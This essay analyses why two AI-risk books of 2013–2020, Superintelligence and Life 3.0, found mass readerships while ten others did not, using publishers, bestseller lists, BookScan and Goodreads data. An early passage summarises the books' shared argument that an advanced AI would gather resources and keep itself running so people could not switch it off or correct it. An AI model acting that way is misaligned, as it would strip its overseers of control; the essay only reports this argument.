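# Why some AI risk books of 2013–2020 found mass readership and others did not

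## The twelve books and how a book reaches readers

Between 2013 and 2020, authors warned general readers in about a dozen books that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end in catastrophe. Two of these books became bestsellers: *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Life 3.0* (2017), by the Swedish-American cosmologist Max Tegmark. Most of the others sold far fewer copies, although several had large commercial publishers and one was by a leading AI researcher.

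The books share a core argument, which some of the writers defend and others mainly report. Humans control the planet through intelligence, since many animals are stronger or faster. Armstrong (2014) wrote in *Smarter Than Us* that people will hand over the steering wheel once machines are smarter, and Bostrom compared humanity's prospects with those of gorillas, whose fate already depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. AI may come to exceed human abilities and, in the extreme case, become a superintelligence, far better than humans at almost every intellectual task. Its goals may differ from ours, because engineers have to specify an objective and can easily leave out something that people care about. Even without malice, a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and keep itself running, since it cannot achieve the goal once someone switches it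 off, so people might no longer be able to correct it. At worst, the result would be human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, and writers on the subject call the risk of such an outcome an existential risk.

Beyond that core, the authors differ. Tegmark laid out twelve possible futures, several of them pleasant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019) that engineers build machines that stay uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. But books with much the same warning sold very differently, so the warning alone cannot explain the difference in sales.

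### The list

This comparison covers books first published between 2013 and 2020, written for general readers, and with catastrophe from advanced AI as one of their main subjects. Twelve books meet these criteria, some of them narrowly. There may well be others among self-published titles, which are hard to trace.

Seven of the twelve came from trade publishers, which sell to the general public through bookshops. The first was *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, for which the American author James Barrat interviewed AI researchers. Tegmark's book followed in 2017. Three trade books came out in 2019: Russell's; *Possible Minds*, a collection of twenty-five essays edited by Brockman (2019); and *The AI Does Not Hate You*, reportage by the British science writer Chivers (2019). The philosopher Toby Ord surveyed the threats to humanity's survival in *The Precipice* (2020), and Brian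 Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came out that October.

A university press usually belongs to a university and mainly publishes scholarly books and journals. Outside scholars review its manuscripts, and most such presses run at a loss that the parent university covers. Many also publish trade books for lay readers, which go through the same review. Two examples are *Superintelligence*, from Oxford University Press, and *The Technological Singularity* (Shanahan, 2015), a paperback in MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, told his university that he hoped anyone with a basic understanding of computers could follow his book, according to Imperial College London's *Professor of Cognitive Robotics, Murray Shanahan has recently published a new book*.

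The remaining three books took less usual routes. *Architects of Intelligence* (Ford, 2018) was published by Packt, a professional press that usually sells manuals to programmers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, commissioned the ebook *Smarter Than Us* from the Oxford mathematician Stuart Armstrong and announced it in *New eBook* (MIRI, 2014). Buyers on MIRI's website can pay any amount, including nothing, with a suggested price of $2.99, and the whole text is free to read online.

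*Surviving AI* (Chace, 2015) appears to be self-published, meaning that the author is also the publisher and pays for editing, design and marketing. The catalogue entry gives the publisher as "Three Cs". Calum Chace, a retired businessman, founded a company called 3Cs Limited, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Calum Chace, MBA*. In *Eight big (AI) announcements in 2015*, he invited readers to write to him at a 3cs address. The label in the table below is an inference from these facts.

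| Author | Book | First published | Publisher | Type of publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrat | *Our Final Invention* | October 2013 | Thomas Dunne Books | Trade |
| Armstrong | *Smarter Than Us* | February 2014 | MIRI | Research nonprofit |
| Bostrom | *Superintelligence* | July 2014 | Oxford University Press | University press |
| Chace | *Surviving AI* | July 2015 | Three Cs | Self-published (inferred) |
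| Shanahan | *The Technological Singularity* | August 2015 | MIT Press | University press |
| Tegmark | *Life 3.0* | August 2017 | Knopf (US), Allen Lane (UK) | Trade |
| Ford | *Architects of Intelligence* | November 2018 | Packt | Professional press |
| Brockman (editor) | *Possible Minds* | February 2019 | Penguin Press | Trade |
| Chivers | *The AI Does Not Hate You* | June 2019 | Weidenfeld & Nicolson | Trade |
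| Russell | *Human Compatible* | October 2019 | Viking | Trade |
| Ord | *The Precipice* | March 2020 | Bloomsbury (UK), Hachette (US) | Trade |
| Christian | *The Alignment Problem* | October 2020 | Norton | Trade |

### Doubtful cases

*The Precipice* is included because of the weight Ord gave to AI, although he also wrote about climate change, nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He put the total chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with AI the largest single contributor, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. He gave AI about one chance in ten, more than half of the total, and nuclear war about one in a thousand. The cosmologist Martin Rees covered a similar range of dangers in *On the Future* (2018) but did not give AI that kind of priority, so his book is not included. Separating the two is a matter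 of judgement, since one could fairly say that *The Precipice* is also about something other than AI.

The difficulty with Chivers's book is that it is at least as much about people as about machines. His publisher's catalogue describes it as being about AI risk but "more importantly about a community", the rationalists, a loose movement of people who try to reason more carefully, many of whom worry about AI. Still, readers who finish the book will have encountered the argument about AI risk, and a long-time member of the movement wrote in *Book review* that the explanation was well organized and simple enough for a broad audience.

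*The Alignment Problem* is a weaker candidate. Christian opens with failures of existing software, such as a program that completed word analogies by turning a male doctor into a female nurse, according to Kirkus Reviews. But the cover text mentions "ethical and potentially existential risks", and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group with which Christian had long been involved, presented the book in *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020) as a chronicle of technical AI safety, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

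It is debatable whether the two collections deal with catastrophe enough to count as AI risk books. Ford interviewed twenty-three people and asked all of them about jobs, the path to human-level AI, and risks. The risks included hacking, bias and autonomous weapons, as well as machines that escape human control, a danger Ford called "much more futuristic and speculative". He sought out Bostrom to cover that danger properly, and nearly everyone he interviewed commented on it. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum observed in *Book review* that the interviewees differ widely in how seriously they take the danger, and that they include Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, who were once among its loudest sceptics. *Possible Minds* fits the category better. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Possible Minds* (2018), its contributors all ask what dangers AI might present to humankind, though they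 disagree on the answers.

One could also question whether the most famous book on the list, Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, meets the requirement of addressing general readers. A reviewer for the journal Information Research warned in 2017 that it is not an easy read and could not be described as popular science. But that is a judgement on the prose, and Oxford sold the paperback at £9.99, the price of an ordinary bookshop paperback and far below that of a typical scholarly monograph.

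Some well-known books of the period clearly fail the rule. Ford's earlier *Rise of the Robots* (2015) is about unemployment, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) that people overestimate what AI can do.

Excluding the books by Ord, Chivers, Christian, Ford and Brockman would leave seven. Both bestsellers would remain, but the comparison group would shrink to five books, of which only Barrat's and Russell's came from trade publishers.

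### From proposal to paperback

A trade nonfiction book usually begins as a proposal, a document of a few dozen pages with a sample chapter, which a literary agent sends to editors. (John Brockman, the editor of *Possible Minds*, also founded a literary agency.) During acquisition, an editor who wants the book persuades colleagues in sales and marketing that it will earn enough to justify its cost, and the firm offers the author an advance, a payment against future royalties. University presses also consider reports from outside scholars when deciding. Many people then work on the book. The copyright page of Ford's book lists an acquisition editor, a project editor, a content development editor, a proofreading firm, two designers, a production editor, a marketing manager and an editorial director.

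Months before publication, sales representatives show the publisher's forthcoming books to the people who buy stock for bookshops. Their orders help the publisher decide how many copies to print before the book is out. Shops can generally return unsold copies, so a large order is a sign of confidence but doesn't guarantee readers. If the first printing is small and demand jumps, shops run out, and a reprint can take weeks to arrive. Ebooks and audiobooks don't run out, but they can't restock a shop's front table. Publishers also tend to spend their marketing money on the books they paid the most for and printed the most copies of, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether they predicted a success or helped to cause it.

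Booksellers and librarians read trade reviews, which appear early enough to affect their orders. Publishers Weekly reviewed Brockman's collection *Possible Minds* in October 2018, four months before it went on sale, and Penguin Press also put the book on NetGalley, a website through which publishers send digital copies to reviewers and booksellers. Newspaper reviews, interviews and talks cluster around publication, because shops soon need the display space for newer books.

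Some of this publicity depends on what editors and producers happen to be planning. In September 2015, about five weeks after his book came out, Shanahan appeared on BBC Breakfast and Radio 4's *Today* programme on the same day, as Imperial College London noted. The BBC was running a week of items on intelligent machines at the time.

Promotion can also go badly wrong. Ord's team had a careful plan, which one of his collaborators described in *Toby Ord's 'The Precipice' is published!*. The book would come out in Britain on 5 March 2020 and in America on 24 March, together with an audiobook narrated by Ord. Newsletter subscribers could get the opening chapters free, and the collaborator encouraged readers who liked the book to post reviews. Then Covid-19 ended Ord's promotional tour. A reviewer of *The Precipice* recounted this in *Book review* with some relish for the irony, since pandemics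 were among the disasters Ord had warned about.

A hardback that does reasonably well gets a paperback, often about a year later, at a lower price and with a second, smaller round of publicity. The paperback of Brockman's *Possible Minds* (2020) appeared almost exactly a year after the hardback. Chivers's paperback came out after nineteen months, and his publisher gave it a new title, *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy* (Hachette, 2021), so any count of his readers has to include both titles. Shanahan's and Chace's books were available in paperback from the start.

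For a translation, a foreign publisher buys the right to publish the book in its own language, pays a translator, and then has to seek orders and publicity again in the new market. Foreign editors like evidence that a book has sold at home, so translations tend to follow success and then add to it. British and American rights are also often sold separately, which is why the table lists two publishers each for Tegmark and Ord.

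A self-publishing author can skip most of these steps. The Alliance of Independent Authors, in *Why Self-Publishing?*, attributes this change to digital technology, which now lets printers produce copies to order and authors distribute ebooks directly to readers worldwide. Nobody has to guess how many copies to print first, and no editor can reject the book. But the author has no sales representatives and usually little chance of a newspaper review.

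### The explanations on offer

Several parts of this process could explain why two of the twelve books reached so many more readers than the others. One is the publisher's money, salesforce and reputation. Another is the author's platform, the book trade's term for the audience and standing an author has before the book appears. A third is public endorsement by people who are famous for other reasons, such as Elon Musk, who recommended both bestsellers. A fourth is press coverage, which is closely tied to endorsements because a famous person's remark about a book is itself news.

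Timing may have mattered too. Public interest in AI changed over these eight years, notably in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, so a book published in 2013 had a different public from one published in 2017. Other explanations are based on how frightening or hopeful the author sounds and how hard the book is to read.

The last possible explanation is chance. Readers choose books partly because other readers have chosen them, so a small early lead can grow into a large one regardless of the book's quality. Sociologists call this cumulative advantage.

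## How many people read them: sales, bestseller lists and ratings

Explaining why two of the twelve books did better than the rest requires some measure of how well each did. Nobody counts readers directly. Publishers and shops record sales, newspapers rank books by sales, and some readers rate them online, but each source covers only part of a book's audience.

In this comparison, a book has a mass readership if it reportedly sold at least 100,000 copies or appeared on a general weekly national bestseller list. This is a working threshold, and the publishing trade has no official one. For scale, Oxford University Press was pleased with a textbook on European law that sold nearly 3,000 copies, 63% over target, according to its *Annual Report of the Delegates of the University Press 2014/15* (2015). The target must therefore have been around 1,800. By contrast, *Astrophysics for People in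 a Hurry*, by the American astronomer Neil deGrasse Tyson, came out in May 2017 and had sold 388,890 print copies in the United States by 24 September, according to Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction*. A book that sells 100,000 copies is therefore a big success for a university press but still far behind the most popular science writing.

The number of people who buy a book also differs from the number who read it, because some buyers never open their copy and a single library copy can have dozens of readers. It is even harder to measure how many people finish a book, because the companies that sell e-books can see how far their customers read but rarely publish the data.

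People can also talk about a book without having read it. The *FHI Final Report* recounts that Britain's prime minister quoted Ord's *The Precipice* in a speech to the United Nations General Assembly. FHI, the Future of Humanity Institute, was the Oxford research centre where both Bostrom and Ord worked, and it closed in 2024. The quotation is impressive for a book about existential risk, but it doesn't show how many people bought a copy.

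### What BookScan counts

BookScan, a commercial service that collects sales data from shops and online retailers, is the closest thing to a public count of American book sales. Publishers and agents pay for access, and everyone else mostly sees the figures when a trade magazine such as Publishers Weekly prints the top of a list.

BookScan counts only print copies sold in the outlets that report to it. It leaves out e-books, audiobooks and copies that authors sell at their own talks. *The Print Bestsellers of 2015* (Cader, 2016), a round-up for the trade newsletter Publishers Lunch, reports that only six books sold a million or more print copies in those outlets in 2015.

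The formats BookScan leaves out can account for a large share of sales. Hillary Clinton's memoir *What Happened* came out in September 2017, and its publisher, Simon & Schuster, reported first-week sales of more than 300,000 copies in all formats, including 167,000 in print, according to *Publishers Weekly newsletters* (2017). BookScan recorded 261,187 copies over the first two weeks, 93,291 of them in the second, which leaves 167,896 for the first. This nearly matches the publisher's print figure, so BookScan counted print sales accurately but missed more than two in every five copies sold that week.

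Clinton's book was unusual because a famous author's first week includes many advance orders, so BookScan figures shouldn't all be scaled up by the same proportion. But a count of print sales for an AI risk book is best treated as a minimum.

### How the Times compiles its lists

A bestseller list mentioned on an American book cover is usually one from the New York Times. The newspaper's staff collect confidential sales reports from a selection of shops, chains and online retailers, and weight them to estimate sales across the country. They publish the ranking without the sales figures.

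According to the notes printed with the New York Times' *Print Hardcover Best Sellers* (2014), some books are excluded because the paper does not actively track categories such as perennial sellers, required classroom reading, textbooks and crossword books. An asterisk marks a book whose sales are barely distinguishable from those of the book above it. A dagger means that some bookshops reported bulk orders for the book.

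The Times ranking and BookScan's figures do not always match, even at the top of the list. In mid-September 2014 BookScan recorded 24,450 first-week sales of *13 Hours*, an account of the attack on the American compound in Benghazi, and 17,068 sales of *What If?*, Randall Munroe's book of comic science, according to Publishers Weekly (2014). The Times list for what appears to be the same week, reproduced in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2014), ranks *What If?* first, above *13 Hours*. The difference probably comes from the paper's choice of shops and its weighting, so small differences in rank mean little.

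It matters which New York Times bestseller list a book was on. The weekly hardcover nonfiction list is general, so a book about AI competes there with political memoirs and celebrity autobiographies. When these books came out, the Times also published monthly lists for particular subjects, including science and business. A book faced much less competition on those and could appear on one without coming close to making the weekly list.

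Publishers and agents rarely point out the difference between specialized and general bestseller lists. In May 2014 the literary agency Janklow & Nesbit (2014) announced that Lewis Dartnell's *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization after a disaster, had debuted at number 17 on the "Science Times bestseller list". The agency named the list, but a later book jacket could easily shorten the claim to "New York Times bestseller" without breaking any rule. The threshold for mass readership therefore counts only general weekly lists.

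### *Superintelligence*: a quarter of a million copies, slowly

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls *Superintelligence* a New York Times bestseller, and so has Oxford University, but neither specifies which list. The book's documented rank is seventeenth on the monthly science list for August 2014. Dartnell's book held the same rank on that list a few months earlier.

That ranking may slightly understate how well the book sold. Its official American publication date was 1 September, so the August figure probably reflects copies that reached buyers early. Even so, a place on the science list doesn't meet the threshold. Other technology books did reach the weekly general list that year. *The Second Machine Age*, a book on automation and the economy by the MIT researchers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, spent two weeks there and peaked at ninth, according to its page on The Bestseller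 Observatory, an online archive of Times lists.

*Superintelligence* qualifies through its total sales instead. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a case study submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, which is used to grade British universities' research for funding, reports that the book had sold over 250,000 copies worldwide and been published in 31 languages. The case study covers the period to the end of 2020.

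The university had a reason to make this figure look large, since money depended on showing that its research had affected the world. None of the documents listed as corroboration is a sales statement, and the case study doesn't specify whether the total includes e-books, audiobooks or translations sold by foreign publishers. But Oxford University Press is a department of the university, so whoever wrote the case study could have asked it for the number. Even if the true figure were half as large, *Superintelligence* would still pass the threshold.

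The case study also says that the book "has reached over 7,000,000 people", but this figure is a less reliable measure of readership because it matches the combined online views of Bostrom's TED talk.

Oxford University Press's 2015 report is consistent with strong sales of *Superintelligence*, though it gives no total. The publisher put the book at the head of the year's "conspicuous publishing successes". It also singled out another of its 2014 titles, *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar*, for having already sold over 33,000 copies in print and digital formats. If 33,000 was worth highlighting, 250,000 was extraordinary for this publisher, even allowing for the longer period.

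*Superintelligence* sold 250,000 copies but rarely appeared on the bestseller lists because its sales were spread over several years. It averaged about 740 copies a week over the roughly 339 weeks from its British publication in July 2014 to the end of 2020.

In the week ending 24 September 2017, the books in fifteenth and sixteenth place on BookScan's hardcover nonfiction list sold 5,571 and 5,508 copies, and the book in twenty-fifth place sold 4,133. These figures cover only American print sales, while the average of 740 copies a week is worldwide. A book selling steadily at that rate would not have come close to the top twenty-five, even if every copy had been a hardcover sold in the United States.

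If a book sold 5,500 copies a week for two weeks and then stopped selling, its author could truthfully call it a national bestseller, with total sales of 11,000 copies. At its average pace, *Superintelligence* would have passed that total in fifteen weeks, with more than six years of sales still to come.

*Superintelligence* presumably sold much faster in some weeks than in others, which an average doesn't show. The sales needed for a ranking also vary. The top hardcover nonfiction book in the mid-September 2014 BookScan list sold 25,757 copies, while three years later Clinton's memoir sold 93,291 in its second week. In fiction, 4,171 copies were enough for sixteenth place in September 2014, according to *‘Wolf in White Van’ Drives Ahead* (Kirch, 2014). A few thousand American sales in a single week might therefore have put *Superintelligence* on a general list, but its total sales don't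 show whether it ever had such a week.

### *Life 3.0*: two weeks on the list

Tegmark's book entered the Times weekly hardcover nonfiction list at number 11 on 17 September 2017, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2017). LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2017) shows it at number 15, the last place on the list, a week later. The Bestseller Observatory's *Life 3.0* lists a total run of two weeks. The Times also ranked the book on its monthly business list in September and October.

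This meets the threshold, but *Life 3.0* is unlikely to have sold many more than 3,000 copies that week. The Times lists appear about two weeks after the sales they measure, so the list of 24 September covers the week ending on the 9th. *The Vietnam War*, a companion to the television series by Ken Burns and Lynn Novick, was eighth on that list. BookScan had counted 6,402 copies of it by 17 September, a total that covers both the listed week and the week after. Eighth place therefore probably took around 3,000 copies, and *Life 3.0* was seven places lower.

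By the week ending 24 September, *Life 3.0* was outside BookScan's top twenty-five, so it sold no more than about 4,100 print copies in the United States that week. It presumably sold more in its first week, but the two weeks together probably came to fewer than 10,000.

*Life 3.0* ranked much lower in independent bookshops. In the week that the Times put it eleventh, it was 34th on the hardcover nonfiction list that the American Booksellers Association (2017) compiles from those shops' sales, and it was 39th on the association's next list. Part of the gap comes from the rules, because the association's list includes cookery, business and self-help titles that the Times generally ranks elsewhere. But few of the books just above *Life 3.0* were of those kinds. The more likely explanation is that it sold relatively well online and in the big chains, and less well in small shops.

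*Life 3.0* has no reported sales total. Penguin, its British publisher, calls it "the international bestseller" on its page for the book, but that phrase doesn't indicate how many copies were sold. The book therefore meets the threshold only through its place on a general weekly bestseller list, whereas *Superintelligence* has a reported total but no documented place on such a list. Neither would qualify under a stricter definition that required both.

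### What ratings can stand in for

Ratings on Goodreads, a website where people record and score what they read, are a rough check on how many people read a book. *Life 3.0* had 27,842 ratings in June 2026, averaging 3.99 out of 5, according to Goodreads' *Max Tegmark* page.

Ratings track reading more closely than sales do, because people usually rate a book after they finish it or give up on it, although the site doesn't require this. The count also includes people who borrowed the book or listened to it, whichever publisher their copy came from.

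Goodreads rating counts have serious drawbacks as a measure of readership, though. Goodreads users are not typical readers, and the site is mostly used in English. Ratings accumulate over time, so a book from 2014 has had longer to collect them than one from 2020, and a count taken in 2026 includes ratings from people who read an old AI book after the subject became major news. The ratio of ratings to copies sold also varies.

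Even so, judging by its ratings, *Life 3.0* had probably passed 100,000 readers by June 2026. If it had fewer, more than a quarter of them must have rated it on Goodreads, which seems very unlikely because so many people read books without ever opening an account there. The ratings can't show whether it passed 100,000 by 2020, when Oxford's count for *Superintelligence* ends.

*Life 3.0* also had many more ratings than Tegmark's earlier book on cosmology, *Our Mathematical Universe*, which had 8,600 on the same date despite being older. Goodreads listed 70 editions of *Life 3.0* and 42 of the cosmology book. The site counts new formats, reissues and translations as editions, so the 70 can't be compared with the 31 languages of *Superintelligence*.

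Ratings would be most useful for comparing the twelve books with one another. That would require rating counts for every book, taken on the same day and including both of Chivers's titles.

### Bulk orders and *What We Owe the Future*

A place on the Times list shows that shops reported a lot of sales in one week, but not that thousands of people each decided to buy the book. A company may order five hundred copies for a conference, or an author's supporters may buy a stack to give away. The Times prints a dagger beside a title when shops report bulk orders like these.

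The best-known example from a related subject is *What We Owe the Future*, published in 2022, just after the period covered here. In it, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill argues that people alive today should care much more about future generations. MacAskill is a founder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. The book reached number seven on the New York Times hardcover nonfiction list, with a dagger to show that some retailers had reported bulk orders.

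Some members of the movement noticed the dagger and asked in public how much of the book's success was their own doing. A member of the team promoting the book replied that there had been large purchases for people attending a couple of MacAskill's events, and that several university groups had ordered copies early in the summer for autumn reading groups. The team had wanted early orders so that the publisher would print enough copies, since the original plan was for a very small first printing, typical of a philosophy book. The team member said these purchases were a minority of sales.

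Another reader fairly complained that "a minority" could mean 1% or 49%. We can estimate how much this matters by using the BookScan list from September 2017 as a stand-in for a typical autumn week. The seventh book on that list sold 16,378 copies. If 49% of those had been bulk orders, the remaining 8,353 would still have put it in twelfth place. If 10% had been bulk orders, it would have dropped one place.

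So if the team member was right, ordinary buyers alone would probably have put *What We Owe the Future* on the list, though lower down. But the team member was describing sales overall, and bulk orders could have made up a larger share of the first week, because shops usually record advance orders as sales when a book comes out. If that share was 70%, ordinary sales would have been about 4,900, which on the 2017 figures would have put the book eighteenth, outside the top fifteen.

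A movement of a few thousand committed people can move a book far up a bestseller list in one week. On the 2017 list, 4,000 extra copies would have lifted the book in twenty-fifth place to thirteenth. A single week's rank is therefore weak evidence of interest among the general public. A total built up over several years is harder for such a group to produce. None of this means that anyone cheated, and copies bought for a student reading group may well be read more carefully than copies bought as Christmas presents.

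The dagger marks bulk orders that shops report, so a title without one may still have had bulk orders. The online copies of the September 2017 lists show no symbols beside any title, and there is no sign that bulk orders put *Life 3.0* on the list.

### The twelve books sorted

In the table, a book below the threshold counts as having a moderate readership if it sold 10,000 to 100,000 copies and a small one if it sold fewer.

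| Readership | Books | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | *Superintelligence* | Over 250,000 copies worldwide by the end of 2020, formats not stated (University of Oxford) |
| Mass | *Life 3.0* | Two weeks on the Times hardcover nonfiction list in September 2017, peaking at 11 |
| Moderate | None placed | |
| Small | None placed | |
| Unknown | *Our Final Invention*, *Smarter Than Us*, *Surviving AI*, *The Technological Singularity*, *Architects of Intelligence*, *Possible Minds*, *The AI Does Not Hate You*, *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice*, *The Alignment Problem* | No sales total or list position established |

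"Unknown" means only that the evidence behind this comparison lacks a sales figure, so it shouldn't be read as "small". The publishers know what they sold, and figures for some of these books may well be public.

A few of the ten would be hard to classify even with good data. *Smarter Than Us* is free to read online, so it could have a respectable readership despite tiny sales. *The Precipice* had separate British and American publishers, so neither publisher's sales figure would be complete. A self-published book like *Surviving AI* may sell mainly as an e-book, and BookScan doesn't count e-books. Shanahan's *The Technological Singularity* is the kind of short introduction that lecturers assign to students, and the Times bestseller lists don't track required reading.

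There is decent evidence that two AI risk books became bestsellers. The other ten are usually said to have sold far less, which is plausible. It would be surprising, for example, if a professional press had quietly sold 250,000 copies of *Architects of Intelligence*. But for most of the ten the claim rests on reputation, and *Superintelligence* shows why that is risky. Without one line in a funding document, the public record of its sales would consist of seventeenth place on a science list and some praise from its publisher. *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* both had large trade publishers, and either could have sold steadily for years without appearing on a weekly bestseller list. Anyone with a BookScan subscription could check their American print sales in a few minutes.

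## The publisher and the author's reputation

A powerful publisher can put a book in front of many possible buyers, and a well-known author can bring an existing audience. *Life 3.0* had both advantages. *Superintelligence* came from a university press and a philosopher whom few general readers had heard of, so neither advantage seems strictly necessary for a mass readership. It is harder to tell how much they help, because ten of the twelve books have no established sales total or bestseller-list position.

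### What a large publisher can do

Publisher reach is a publisher's ability to get a book stocked and noticed. It includes the first printing, the orders that sales representatives win from bookshops, the publicity staff, the author's tour and foreign rights sales.

Much of what outsiders know about the publishing industry comes from a court case. In 2022 Judge Florence Pan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia stopped Penguin Random House, the largest publisher in the United States, from buying its rival Simon & Schuster. Her *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) describes the industry based on twelve days of evidence and argument, including testimony from publishers, agents and authors.

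Five publishers, known as the Big Five, held nearly 60% of the American trade book market in 2021. They have separate teams for sales, publicity and marketing. The sales staff persuade shops to take a book and display it prominently, and the publicists know the producers who choose guests for television and radio. Penguin Random House employs data scientists to study Amazon's search algorithm and pays for better positions in the results. At a small publisher, a few people may do all of this as well as the editing.

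The writer Andrew Solomon testified that book review editors will at least look closely at a title that Scribner calls major, while a book from an obscure press is likely to go to a junior reader. Solomon chose Scribner, an imprint of Simon & Schuster, for *The Noonday Demon* partly because of its sales and marketing resources, Fortune (2022) reported.

Publishers Weekly listed books due out in September 2014, the month *Superintelligence* went on sale in America, and gave the announced first printings for many of them. Viking announced 75,000 copies of *The Sense of Style*, a writing guide by the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Crown announced 200,000 of *Zero to One*, by the investor Peter Thiel. The announced printings of *What If?* and *13 Hours* were 200,000 and 250,000, ten to twelve times the first-week sales BookScan recorded for each.

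These figures may be too high, since publishers also announce big printings to encourage shops to order more copies. The 2013 volume of *The Best American Science and Nature Writing*, a more modest science title, had an announced printing of 25,000, according to Publishers Weekly (2013).

### Does a large publisher sell more copies?

The publisher might explain why some of these books reached more readers than others. If large publishers print more copies and promote them harder, and if copies in shops and mentions in the media raise sales, then books from large publishers should sell more.

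This is probably right on average, but a large publisher doesn't promote every book heavily. Penguin Random House publishes more than 2,000 new titles a year in the United States, about eight every working day, which is too many to give each a big campaign. According to Authors Alliance's *Opinion Released in U.S. v. Bertelsmann* (2022), a commentary on the ruling from a nonprofit that represents authors, likely top sellers go through a different system from other books. Editors often compete for them at auction, while many authors struggle to find any publisher. Evidence at the trial showed that auctions accounted for about 40% of books with advances over $250,000, and agents sold the rest through negotiation. The publisher's name is therefore only a rough guide to how much effort went into selling a book.

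Availability and publicity almost certainly raise sales to some extent, since readers can't buy a book that is out of stock. Stephen King testified in court that when a big publisher gets behind a book, it will probably succeed on some level. But Penguin Random House executives have reported that only 35 titles in 100 make a profit, so the company's resources, even if they help, don't make most of its books profitable.

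Big Five companies published six of the seven trade books on the list in the US, the UK or both. Macmillan published Barrat, Penguin Random House published Tegmark, Russell and Brockman, and Hachette published Ord in America and Chivers in Britain. Christian's publisher, Norton, is independent. Only one of the six is a documented bestseller, which suggests that a big publisher is not enough to win a mass readership. This evidence is not conclusive, because some of the other five may have sold better than anyone outside the publishers knows.

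A closer comparison is between *Life 3.0*, *Possible Minds* and *Human Compatible*, which Penguin Random House published in just over two years through three of its most respected imprints. All three could draw on the same warehouses and Amazon search specialists, but only *Life 3.0* has a documented place on a general weekly bestseller list. The parent company therefore can't explain that difference. The imprint might, because each one runs its own marketing, and Knopf, which published *Life 3.0*, may have promoted it more heavily.

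Knopf put effort into promoting *Life 3.0*. According to Knopf Doubleday's *Media Center*, the publisher released the book on 29 August 2017, sent Tegmark to Boston, Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco and Seattle, and named a publicist for journalists to call. The page doesn't give the size of the first printing.

A five-city tour is a sign of commitment, but the events sell few books. At 100 copies a stop, the total would have been 500 over the whole tour. *Life 3.0* was probably selling up to about 3,000 copies a week when it reached the bottom of the Times list, so the events could have moved it a place or two but are unlikely to have put it on the list. Independent bookshops often host such events, and *Life 3.0* ranked much lower there. Local radio and newspaper interviews around the tour may have mattered more, though there is no good way to count the sales they produced.

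Barrat had some of the same help four years earlier. His imprint, Thomas Dunne Books, belonged to St. Martin's Press, which is part of Macmillan. St. Martin's offered digital review copies of the book until April 2016, according to NetGalley's *Our Final Invention*. Oxford took down its review copies of *Superintelligence* two weeks after American publication. Macmillan's lecture agency, Macmillan Speakers, advertised Barrat as a speaker, and his book later came out in paperback.

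*Our Final Invention* may not have been one of its publisher's main titles, but the evidence is slight. Publishers Weekly's long list of science titles for autumn 2013 includes only one St. Martin's book, which is about renewable energy. But Barrat's book may have been in another category, and a trade magazine's list is a poor measure of a marketing budget. A missing print run would not mean much either, since St. Martin's gave no figure for any of its books on the September 2014 list.

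Barrat's book had a large publisher but very likely sold far fewer copies than Bostrom's. This suggests that the publisher does not decide whether a book finds a mass readership, though the evidence is weaker without a sales figure.

### The books with the least reach

By contrast, Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us*, Chace's *Surviving AI* and Ford's *Architects of Intelligence* had no large trade publisher. A research institute published Armstrong's book and offered the ebook on its own website, so there was no first printing and no sales representative showing it to shops. Chace apparently published his own book, and Pan concluded that self-publishing could not compete with the big companies. Ford's publisher, Packt, sold mainly to programmers.

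None of the three has a documented mass readership, as the publisher explanation predicts. *Smarter Than Us* is the best comparison with *Superintelligence*. Sandberg (2024) recalled in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had hired Armstrong in 2011 and that he was working there with Bostrom. Their books came out five months apart and gave much the same warning. Armstrong's was easier to read, and buyers could choose to pay nothing for it.

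*Superintelligence* seems nearly certain to have reached many more people, and its publisher is an obvious reason. But the book is also far longer and more thorough, and Bostrom was the better known of the two authors. A short ebook is harder to review, display or give as a present. The comparison suggests that having a proper publisher matters more than having one of the five largest.

Oxford University Press sells books around the world. It priced the American hardback of *Superintelligence* at $29.95, close to the $28 that Knopf charged for *Life 3.0*. Foreign rights sold widely, and the book appeared in 31 languages. Calling it a university-press book can wrongly suggest that Oxford printed only a few hundred copies for libraries.

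### *Superintelligence* runs short

Oxford seems to have printed too few copies of *Superintelligence*. A member of MacAskill's promotion team, explaining the early orders for *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, recalled that *Superintelligence* had sold out or run low early on, which delayed shipments on launch day. The same person said a reprint can take more than a month.

A team member working on a different book made this remark in passing, eight years after the event, and didn't specify how many copies Oxford had printed or whether the shortage was in Britain or America. Still, the team had a practical reason to find out what had gone wrong, and a shortage at launch would help explain why the book has no documented place on a general weekly list.

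Virtually all New York Times bestsellers gather momentum from the first week, according to Albert-László Barabási, who studies networks at Northeastern University in Boston. Without that momentum, he explained in the university's *Scientists decode what makes a New York Times bestseller*, "you may sell lots of copies, but you will not make the list". *Success in books*, a 2018 study of sales patterns by Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, including Barabási, found that most bestsellers peak within ten weeks of release. A reprint that takes more than a month would use up nearly half of that time.

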